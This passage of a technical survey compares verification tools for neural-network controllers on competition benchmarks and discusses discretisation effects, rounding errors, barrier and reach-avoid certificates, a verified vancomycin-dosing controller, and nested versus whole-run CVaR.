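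In the competition, nearly all the plants evolve in continuous time, while the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. A tool reports each task as verified, falsified or unknown. To falsify a requirement, CORA finds a violating run by simulation and then encloses it in a computed reachable set, because the simulation has numerical errors.

The table gives the 2026 times in seconds for some of the tasks. The tools verified the requirement unless marked otherwise. A question mark means "unknown", and a dash means the tool reported no result.

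| Task | States | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | ? | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | ? |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
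| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 6.8 (falsified) | 6.1 (falsified) | 1.9 (falsified) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | ? |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | ? | – | ? |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller initial set) | ? | – |

Several tasks have multiple versions, with different controllers or starting conditions. If each version counts separately, CORA settled 20 of 23 as posed, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of 22.

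Some verdicts depend on how the task is modeled. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond to most advisories with any of several accelerations. The analyses simplified this by fixing one rule for the pilot's choice. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify that no near mid-air collision occurs if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, CORA and CROWN-Reach find a collision. The certificate for the middle acceleration therefore does not cover every permitted response.

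The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools verify that it meets the requirement with sampled control.

### The discrete-time comparison

*Closing the Loop* compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the same competition. It used discrete-time versions of the plants obtained with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change at the start of each step stays constant until the next.

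CLIPPER solved 10 instances, CORA 8 and immrax 7, while CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved 4 each. Some instances counted as solved without being certified, because four of the 12 requirements do not hold in the discretised models, and for these a tool only had to compute the reachable sets. Of the eight requirements that do hold, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five.

The table gives times in seconds for seven instances. A question mark means "inconclusive", and a dash means the tool does not support the instance.

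| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | ? | 12 | 111 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | ? | ? | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | ? | 20 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | ? | ? | – | – |
| Airplane (requirement fails) | 15 | ? | 61 | ? | – | – |
| Quadrotor | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | – |
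| Spacecraft docking | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | – |

An inconclusive result is not evidence that the loop is unsafe, because the tool may have stopped with an error or computed sets too large to prove the requirement.

The Unicycle row shows how running time varies with the way a tool represents sets. OVERTVerify's mixed-integer problems took four and a half hours. CLIPPER took 79 seconds, partly because it stores each reachable set as an axis-aligned box and must split the problem more often to offset the wrapping effect. CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13 seconds. CORA also produced the smallest final sets on six instances, and CLIPPER did so on two.

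On the 12-state airplane, CLIPPER and immrax computed reachable sets where CORA could not. These sets cannot be used to prove the airplane safe, because it violates its safety requirement. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in a few seconds. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify could not handle the airplane because their encodings became too large. The other instances these two tools do not support have sigmoid or tanh neurons, which their encodings cannot represent.

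These rankings do not hold in continuous time. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the continuous-time quadrotor in the competition, yet neither solved its discretised version. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so CLIPPER's developers modified its source code for the comparison. They kept its competition settings, which were chosen for a different problem.

### Discretisation can change the verdict

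A proof about a discretised model does not cover the continuous plant, because the two can behave very differently. In the TORA task, the controller influences a cart on a spring by rotating a weight that the cart carries. Without the weight, the real cart would oscillate with constant amplitude, but Euler's method with step length h multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + h²) at every step. With h = 0.5 seconds, the amplitude grows by 12% per step and triples in ten steps. Two TORA instances use this step length and require the cart to reach a goal region. Both discretised models violate this requirement, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it in continuous time.

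A third TORA instance has a step of 1 second and requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. *Closing the Loop* reports certificates from five tools, but they cannot apply to the model as printed. After three Euler steps, the cart's position is

−2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2d₀ + d₁,

where x₁ is the initial position (0.6 to 0.7), x₂ is the initial velocity (−0.7 to −0.6), and d₀ and d₁ are the effects of the weight, each at most 0.1 in size. The result is never above −2.1, so every run leaves the permitted range whatever the controller does. The certificates must therefore concern a different discretisation, or they are wrong.

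A more accurate discretisation narrows the gap. Xie and Alanwar used the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, whose error per step of size h is of order h⁵, compared with h² for Euler's method. They proved that both TORA controllers that have to reach a goal meet their requirements. Their certificates still apply only to the discretised model, because they do not bound the discretisation error.

The time between samples also affects CVaR, because a run may come closest to an obstacle between two of them. If a vehicle moves at no more than V metres per second past a fixed obstacle and is sampled every h seconds, its distance from the obstacle can fall at most Vh/2 metres below the smallest sampled distance. An engineer can therefore add Vh/2 to the loss, which raises the CVaR bound by the same amount. At 10 metres per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, the increase is half a metre.

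### Which limit stops a tool

#### State dimension

The difficulty of a task depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verifies the 12-state quadrotor in 33 seconds, while the 4-state docking task, in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, remains unsolved. At the nearest starting position, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, which leaves a margin of less than 2%. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the speed requirement. JuliaReach can prove that the spacecraft meets the requirement if the range of each starting velocity component is halved.

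Dimension matters most when a tool has to split the initial set. Only six of the quadrotor's state variables are uncertain at the start, each within ±0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only when it narrowed the six ranges to ±0.004. Covering the full set would take 100⁶ (a trillion) boxes of that size, and at 10 seconds per box, JuliaReach would need about 300,000 years to check them one after another.

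Computing a CVaR bound by dividing the initial set into cells has the same problem. Splitting each uncertain variable's range into eight intervals would give 262,144 cells for the quadrotor. If each cell took as long as CORA's 33-second run, the analysis would take 100 days on one machine, though it could be split across many machines.

#### Network size and training

The benchmarks hardly test how network size affects the tools, because approximating the plant causes most of the error. The Unicycle controller has 500 neurons, but in CLIPPER's first pass only seven of them could be either on or off. CLIPPER split no neurons on any of the 12 instances, because the predicted improvement from splitting a state was always greater.

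How the controller was trained can matter more than its size. The navigation task has two controllers of equal size, a standard one trained on individual states and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 640 boxes for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one.

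#### Horizon and initial set

The number of steps a tool can cover depends on the width of the initial set. Xie and Alanwar widened the initial set of the TORA task with a sigmoid controller and then extended its horizon. All their methods covered more than 640 control steps at 40 times the original width, but the certificates failed after 32 to 40 steps at 52 times. A stabilising controller shrinks small sets faster than approximation errors enlarge them, so the analysis can continue for a long time. Once a set is so wide that the errors enlarge it faster than the controller shrinks it, the analysis usually fails quickly.

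With the initial set at its original width, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods gave the same sets to eight significant digits. Over the original ten steps, degree-4 Taylor polynomials worked until the initial set was 76 times as wide, and Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree worked until it was 102 times as wide. This advantage disappeared under a strict safety requirement that the state variables stay within ±2.5. All the methods then failed at the same width because the true runs were themselves close to a violation.

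The cart-pole has a long horizon and a strict requirement. After eight seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001. CORA proved this only after each side of the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

### Camera and lidar controllers

All the controllers above take a short list of numbers as input. A camera controller takes thousands of pixels, and no simple formula gives the image that the camera will record in each state. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a generative network that produces a plausible image from the state and a few latent variables, which represent influences such as lighting. Joining the surrogate to the controller, a step called composition, gives a single network from state to command that ordinary tools can analyse.

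Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) applied composition to an automatic braking system that approaches a stopped obstacle. *Closing the Loop* describes their method and extends their results. The plant is linear and has only two state variables, distance and speed. The controller acts 20 times a second, and the surrogate has four latent variables, whose values may change at every step. Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each to find unsafe cells. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe.

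They unrolled the loop and analysed several steps together to avoid enlarging the result of every step to whole grid cells. But the combined network grows with each step, and they could unroll at most three. Their method left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe, some without analysing the images, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the state space, remain undecided.

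#### From the surrogate to the real camera

A proof that uses a surrogate for the camera applies to the real camera only if the surrogate can reproduce the real camera's images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for every state and every real environment, some setting of the surrogate's latent variables produces an image within a distance ε of the real one. If the tool then allows for all latent settings and an extra image error of ε, its reachable set contains every state that the real loop can reach.

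This condition is much weaker than requiring the surrogate to generate images with the right probabilities, but it is still hard to establish because it covers every image the camera could record. A test set can show that ε is too small, but not that it is large enough for weather or objects absent from the data. Increasing ε makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also widens the reachable sets.

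#### Verifying sampled starting states

Ma and colleagues avoid a wide initial set by drawing N starting states at random and verifying each one separately. Each verification covers every latent setting. If V of the N states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For example, if all 2,000 sampled states pass and δ = 0.05, the bound is 97.0%. The exact binomial bound for the same result is 99.85%. Both bounds hold only if the engineer draws the states independently and after training has finished.

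The same approach can bound CVaR. For each sampled starting state, the tool would compute an upper bound on the loss over all latent settings, since the probabilities of the images are unknown. The engineer would apply the DKW formula to these bounds as if they were the sampled losses. Because CVaR is monotone, the result would also bound the CVaR of the true loss, provided that the surrogate satisfies its condition and the losses have a known upper limit.

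A laser scanner, or lidar, is easier to model because geometry determines most of its readings. For the racing car in the hallway, a map of the walls can replace a trained surrogate. But the reading jumps when a beam passes the edge of a wall, and a tool has to analyze both sides of every possible jump. The map also doesn't show where glass or shiny surfaces fail to return a beam, so the model must allow for faulty beams.

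### Rounding errors

The proofs behind these methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0 instead of 1. A network with such large weights could issue a different command from the one in the proof. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) exploited rounding to build networks that a verifier wrongly declared robust.

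Ordinary controllers have much smaller rounding errors, which an engineer can treat as a bounded disturbance. Suppose that rounding changes the next state by at most e, and that each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1.1. After 50 steps, the runs with and without rounding differ by at most about 1,160e. For e = 10⁻⁷ this is about 0.0001, which rarely matters. For e = 10⁻⁴ it is about 0.12, which could use up a small safety margin. Converting a network from one file format to another can also introduce small differences. The CLIPPER paper converted the controllers for immrax and checked that the outputs matched to within 10⁻⁴.

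Interval arithmetic can account for the verifier's own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. JuliaReach uses it to analyze the plant. CLIPPER's soundness theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the program runs in PyTorch on a graphics processor. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify rely on the commercial solver Gurobi, whose default settings tolerate constraint violations of up to one millionth. Errors of this size are unlikely to change the verdict when a requirement holds by a wide margin, but a strict proof has to bound them.

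Xie and Alanwar compared their sets with 200,000 random simulation runs per certificate and found no state outside them in 6,223 certified analyses. Such tests are good at exposing programming errors that affect many runs, but they could easily miss a rounding error that matters only at the edge of a set.

A stronger check is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can examine. Isac and colleagues added this feature to the network verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The checking program can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not search for the proof, and it can use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Marabou's proofs concern a single network, so a closed-loop proof would also need checkable bounds on the plant at every step and, for a continuous plant, on its motion between steps.

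## Barrier certificates for long and unlimited horizons

A reachability proof covers only the steps that the tool computes. A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps with a single check. It is a function B that gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(x⁺) ≤ 0 for every next state x⁺ that the admitted disturbances allow.

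Every run starts with B at or below zero, and the last condition keeps it there at every step, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The conditions do not depend on time. The method does not carry a computed set from one step to the next, so approximation errors cannot accumulate.

For the plant x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, interval arithmetic produced sets that widened by half at every step. If runs start between −1 and 1 and states beyond ±1.2 are unsafe, then B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate, because B(x⁺) = 0.25x² − 1 is at most −0.75 whenever x² ≤ 1.

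Control engineers often already have a Lyapunov function V, the standard tool for proving stability, from which they can build a barrier certificate. V is zero at the loop's resting point, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, so the loop cannot leave a region where V is at most some level ρ. If that region contains every initial state and no unsafe one, V − ρ is a barrier certificate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends this to bounded disturbances by requiring V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + d, where x⁺ is the next state, κ lies between 0 and 1, and d is the most a disturbance can add to V. If d ≤ κρ and V(x) ≤ ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the disturbance cannot push the loop out of the region.

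For a plant in continuous time, the condition on the next state becomes a bound on the rate of change of B, dB/dt ≤ −λB wherever B ≤ 0, for some λ > 0. B may rise while the state is well inside the safe region, but the largest allowed rate of increase shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. A related tool, the control barrier function, requires only that some permitted command satisfies this bound. Certifying a learned controller requires the bound to hold for the command that the network actually issues.

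### When the loop is random

With random noise, B limits the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Suppose that B is never negative, at most η on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and that at every state outside the unsafe set

E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) + c.

Then the run reaches the unsafe set within T steps with probability at most η + cT.

To prove this, we freeze each run when it first enters the unsafe set and let M_t be the value of B at step t. The mean of M_t rises by at most c per step, so E[M_T] ≤ η + cT. M_T is at least 1 if the run has entered the unsafe set by step T and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of having entered is at most E[M_T].

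Suppose the plant and controller above start with x within 0.1 of zero, |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe, and each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. With B(x) = x², η is 0.01. The expected next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001 works. Over 100 steps, the failure probability is at most 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100 = 2%. The bound reaches 100% and becomes uninformative after 9,900 steps, or about eight minutes for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

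If a certificate had η = 0.01 and c = 0, the bound would stay at 1% for every T, and therefore for all time. When c = 0, M_t is a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) traces the version with c > 0 to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012.

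The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For the same loop, using B(x) = x⁴ gives η = 0.0001 and c = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which lowers the 100-step bound from 2% to about 0.01%. The true probability is still far lower, since the state would have to drift more than 80 standard deviations from zero.

To turn such a probability into a CVaR bound, the engineer can enlarge the unsafe set by a distance m and certify that the loop enters the enlarged set with probability at most p, where p ≤ α. If no loss exceeds b, the argument used for truncated noise gives

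CVaR_α(Z) ≤ −m + (p/α)(b + m).

For the underwater vehicle with m = 0.2 metres, b = 3 metres and α = 0.1, a bound of p = 0.001 gives a CVaR of at most −0.17 metres, which passes. With p = 0.02, CVaR is at most +0.44 metres. Other barrier conditions include CVaR in the requirement at each step, which gives a different guarantee.

### Unbounded noise and the all-time bound

In the Gaussian example, no function B achieves c = 0 with η below 1. From every safe state, the noise has a chance of at least q > 0 of pushing the system out in one step, so the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − q)^T, which tends to zero. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point for any bounded safe set with additive Gaussian noise in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. Wu, Ong and Xue prove a related result for noise that stays within a known bounded set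 and can come arbitrarily close to every value in it. The probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state unless the safe set contains a region that no admitted disturbance can push the system out of.

The result is true but can be irrelevant in practice. In the example, the expected time to failure is far longer than the life of any machine. A finite-horizon bound with a small c describes such a loop better than an all-time bound.

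A proof that assumes truncated noise can cover all time, but it applies to the real loop only until the noise first exceeds the cut-off. If the cut-off is 5 standard deviations, a single Gaussian noise value exceeds it with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. An hour at 20 steps a second has 72,000 steps, so the chance that the noise exceeds the cut-off at least once in that hour is about 4%.

### Learning a certificate

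For a plant with a neural controller, nobody can usually guess B. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as B, often together with the controller:

1. Train B on sampled states, with a penalty for each state that violates a condition.
2. Run a checker that tries to prove the conditions over the whole region.
3. If the checker finds a state that violates a condition, add it to the training data and retrain.
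4. Stop when the checker finds a proof or time runs out.

This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The certificate's validity depends only on the final check, so training needs no guarantee of its own.

Li and colleagues warn that the loop often needs a carefully chosen starting network, and that its result can be hard to verify even when correct. They recommend certified training, which divides the region into boxes and uses the checker's own bounds as the training signal. If the proven lower bound on a condition is negative in a box, training adjusts the weights to raise it. If the bound stays negative, the method splits the box and continues. For a quadrotor confined to a plane, they report that a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

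### How the checkers compare

| Checker | Functions it accepts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solver (dReal, Z3) | Logical combinations of equations and inequalities | Number of cases, with little help from graphics processors |
| Sum-of-squares program | Polynomials | Number of coefficients |
| Bound propagation (α,β-CROWN) | Networks combined with common functions such as sines and products | Number of boxes |

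An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it shows that none exists, the certificate is valid. The solver dReal also handles functions such as sine and exponential by allowing a small numerical error. Because of this error, a violation it reports may be spurious, but if it reports that there is no violation, the conditions are proven to hold.

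A sum-of-squares program proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)². Finding the squares is a semidefinite program, and the same program can search for the certificate, so the engineer needs no separate learning loop. On nine polynomial systems, Wu, Ong and Xue's method took 23 to 975 seconds, including 519 seconds for one with six state variables. The program grows with the number of coefficients in the polynomial. A polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients with three state variables and 18,564 with twelve. Neural networks with ReLU or tanh neurons are not polynomials, so the engineer must first approximate them with polynomials and bound the error.

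α,β-CROWN builds on the linear bounds that reachability tools use. It treats the plant, the controller and the certificate as one large function and bounds it over a box of states. The region where B ≤ 0 is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition as "B(x) > 0 or B(x⁺) ≤ 0" and check it on a surrounding box. States with B(x) > 0 then pass automatically. The next state must also stay inside the box, because nothing has checked the certificate outside it.

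The tool first searches for a violation by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it uses branch-and-bound, splitting each box along the state variable with the largest value of the linear bound's slope times the box's width. It handles tens of thousands of boxes at once and can also bound the gradient of B, which a continuous-time condition requires.

The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of twelve variables into four intervals gives 17 million boxes, which a graphics processor can handle, but dividing each into ten gives a trillion.

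Failing to find a barrier certificate does not show that the loop is unsafe. The state that a checker returns violates a condition on one candidate B, and the loop may still be safe from that state. Another B might work, perhaps one of higher degree or with more neurons. It therefore makes sense to run a falsification tool alongside the search, because a simulated violation would show that the loop is unsafe.

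### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

A controller that never moves often satisfies a safety requirement. Many requirements therefore also include reaching a goal, and the task of verification is then to find a lower bound p on the probability that the system reaches the goal without first entering the unsafe set.

Žikelić and colleagues introduced a certificate that a system will, with probability at least p, reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues call it an additive reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V ≥ 0 that is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below 1 has at most a 1 − p chance of ever reaching 1/(1 − p). In the remaining runs, V cannot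 keep falling forever because it is never negative, so these runs must reach the goal. Cao and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes a known region that the system never leaves, which unbounded noise usually rules out.

When V is a network, a checker can test the condition at grid points and require an extra margin to cover the states in between. This margin is proportional to the grid spacing and to the steepest slope of V. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to 1,000,000 between the initial and the unsafe states, so the slope is huge and the grid must be extremely fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 14, which allows a much coarser grid. The method certified probabilities as high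 as 99.9999%.

#### One function per step

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate function R(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps. R(x, i) is meant to be a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely from x within i steps. It must be at most 1 at the goal and at most 0 at unsafe states, and R(x, 0) must be at most 0 everywhere outside the goal. At other states, R(x, i) can exceed the expected value of R(x⁺, i − 1) by at most a small allowance. By induction, the true probability is at least R minus the sum of the allowances. A second set of allowances relaxes the limits at the goal and the unsafe states, because no continuous function can jump from 1 to 0.

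The method assumes polynomial dynamics, a polynomial controller and noise with a known distribution. For a linear system with two state variables, it used polynomials of degree 10 to prove a success probability of at least 0.95 over 20 steps in 58 seconds. The success rate in 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps was 0.96. For an aircraft model with three state variables, degree 6 gave a lower bound of 0.99 over 30 steps in 19 minutes. For a model of the temperature in three rooms, the method took 100 minutes to prove a lower bound of 0.74 over 10 steps, compared with a success rate of 0.82 in simulation.

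Mazouz and colleagues also propose using a single function R for all steps, which takes less computation. Its conditions omit the limit for runs with no steps left, and without it the theorem is false. If the state never moves (x⁺ = x), a function that equals 1 at the start and at the goal and 0 on the unsafe set satisfies every condition. The theorem would then imply that the run reaches the goal with probability 1, although it never does. Cao and colleagues state the missing assumption for unlimited time, which is that the run leaves the region outside the goal with probability 1. Even with that assumption, a single function doesn't bound the probability of reaching the goal by a deadline.

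### When the noise is known only from samples

Computing the expected value of B(x⁺) requires the noise distribution, which engineers seldom know. Wu, Ong and Xue need only independent samples of the disturbances, though they assume that the dynamics are polynomial and known and that the disturbances lie in a known bounded set. They first compute an invariant region, which no disturbance in the set can push the system out of. They then use the samples to show that runs starting outside this region reach it.

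To do this, they look for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the run enters the invariant region. Since h has a maximum, a run that starts with h > 0 must enter the region within some number K of steps. The program enforces the growth condition at every state for each sampled disturbance. With enough samples, a new disturbance also satisfies the condition at every state with probability at least 1 − ε, so with probability at least (1 − ε)^K the run enters the region safely and remains safe forever.

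The method needs about 1,530 samples for a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, with ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence. In one example, the invariant region covered 10% of the safe set, and the certified region covered 87%. The guarantee weakens with distance, from 97% for runs that need one step to 63% for runs that need fifteen. An earlier finite-horizon method guarantees only 0.97^T over T steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps. For the system with six state variables, a guarantee of at least 80% held on 19% of the safe set.

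If the dynamics are unknown too, the guarantee becomes much weaker. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses only observed pairs of a state and its successor. Its certificates show that, from most states in the safe set, the system stays safe at the next step with high probability. A certificate with 20 coefficients needs about 480,000 observed steps to show with 95% confidence that, from 99% of the states, the probability of failure at the next step is at most 1%.

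One proposal applies the guarantee again at every step of a run. However, the guarantee covers 99% of states by volume, and a controller keeps returning to a small part of the state space, so the uncovered 1% could contain the states where the machine spends nearly all its time. Even if every visited state were covered, a 1% chance of failure at each step would reduce the guarantee to 37% after 100 steps.

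### A verified drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a network check with a proof that covers unlimited time. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys.

The patient model treats the body as a single volume V_d that absorbs the drug at rate k_a and eliminates it at rate k_e. A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

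C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

Each dose's contribution rises to a peak and then falls, and the total concentration is the sum of these contributions. With illustrative rates of k_a = 1 and k_e = 0.1 per hour, each contribution peaks 2.6 hours after the dose, at 77% of the concentration the whole dose would produce if the body absorbed it at once.

Every 12 hours, the network reads the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. The team trained it on simulations of 50 patients over 24 days each, with doses set by a hand-written rule.

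#### The proof

Let c be the concentration when the network chooses a dose, and let C_safe be the safety limit. The network must satisfy

c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ C_safe.

The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear in the network's input and output, and the verifier Marabou can check it. The check covers every concentration up to the limit, ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, and stated ranges of temperature and white blood cell count.

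An induction over doses extends the proof to unlimited time. If doses are at least as far apart as the time to the peak, the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when the network chooses the next one. They add up to at most c from then on, and the new dose adds at most C_safe − c. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. In this section's terms, c − C_safe is the barrier function. The team wrote the induction in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The specification language Vehicle translated one statement of the network condition into both a Marabou query and a Rocq assumption, which kept the two consistent.

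The network always outputs a slightly positive dose, but no positive dose is safe when the concentration is exactly at the limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved that the output stays below a small threshold when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and they treated doses below that threshold as zero. A real device would also have to withhold those doses.

#### What the theorem leaves open

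The theorem only rules out overdoses. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy it, and the team did not evaluate how well the trained network treats patients. The Rocq proof also uses Marabou's answer as an axiom, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the result.

The theorem has a gap at the start of treatment. It allows a patient to begin with some drug in the blood, and the first dose depends on that amount, but the total it bounds includes only the doses given afterwards. With the illustrative rates, a patient who started at 90% of the limit could reach about 120% after the second dose without contradicting the theorem. A controller that uses the measured concentration would account for the leftover drug and give less. Adding a decaying term for that drug would close the gap.

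The patient model is a larger concern. It describes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin by infusion for infections outside the gut because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof also treats k_a, k_e and V_d as exact constants, and the team must repeat the network check for each set of values. Kidney damage slows elimination, so k_e can fall during treatment. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour, the largest first dose the certificate permits would take the concentration about 10% over the limit.

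## Applying CVaR at every time step

Barrier certificates for noisy loops limit the average value of a function B at the next step. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, 2020) limits the CVaR of B instead, so the condition depends on the worst next states. An engineer can check this condition one step at a time, without simulating whole runs. However, the CVaR it limits is different from the CVaR of a run's loss.

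### Whole-run and nested CVaR

Whole-run CVaR is the CVaR of Z, the loss of a complete run. Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the run. For each situation before the last step, it averages the loss over the worst fraction α of what can still happen. One step earlier, it treats those averages as losses and averages the worst fraction α of them, and so on back to the start. For two steps,

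nested CVaR = CVaR_α( CVaR_α(Z | first step) ).

Suppose an underwater vehicle has a 0.1 probability of meeting a current in the first step. Its loss is 5 if it meets the current. Otherwise, its loss is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of runs consists of the 9% with a loss of 10, the 10% with a loss of 5 and 1% with no loss, so the whole-run CVaR is 7. After the first step, the CVaR of the remaining loss is 5 with or without the current, so the nested CVaR is 5. If the limit were 6, the closed loop would pass the nested test but fail the whole-run test.

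Nested CVaR can also be much larger than whole-run CVaR. Suppose a gust strikes at each of two steps independently with probability 0.1, and the loss is 1 if both gusts strike and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the whole-run CVaR is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The CVaR of the remaining loss is 1 after a gust at the first step and 0 after no gust. Since a gust at the first step has probability 0.1, it accounts for exactly the worst tenth of first-step outcomes, so the nested CVaR is 1.

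*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) shows that applying a risk measure at every step gives neither a reliable upper bound nor a reliable lower bound on the risk found by applying it once. However, using CVaR at one step and the mean at all others does give a lower bound on whole-run CVaR, and using CVaR at the first step and the worst case afterwards gives an upper bound. With the current, these bounds are 3 and 10.

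### Time consistency

Suppose the vehicle could instead take a detour with a guaranteed loss of 6. At the start, the detour looks better, because the original route's CVaR is 7. After the first step, the original route looks better whether or not there is a current, because its CVaR is then 5. A risk measure is time-consistent if such reversals cannot happen. Whole-run CVaR is not time-consistent, but nested CVaR is, because it computes the risk at each step only from the risk at the next step.

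This matters for dynamic programming, which finds good actions by starting at the last step and working backwards. For each state it stores one number, the lowest risk achievable from there on, but whole-run CVaR requires more information. To reproduce the initial value of 7, the tail fraction would have to change after the first step, to 1 if the current is present and to 0.11 if it is absent. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes this adjustment, which depends on the random events so far. According to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the decomposition that dynamic programming needs holds only for the mean and for worst-case measures. Nested CVaR avoids the problem by applying the same α at every step.

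However, a decision can be time-consistent without being sensible. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent that minimises nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested risk measures that make it time-consistent.

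An engineer can still certify a fixed controller by its whole-run CVaR, because there are no actions left to choose. For a fixed t, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula needs only the ordinary mean of (Z − t)+. The engineer can compute that mean backwards in time if the state also records the largest loss so far, although the extra variable makes the computation larger.

### Bounding whole-run CVaR without the extra variable

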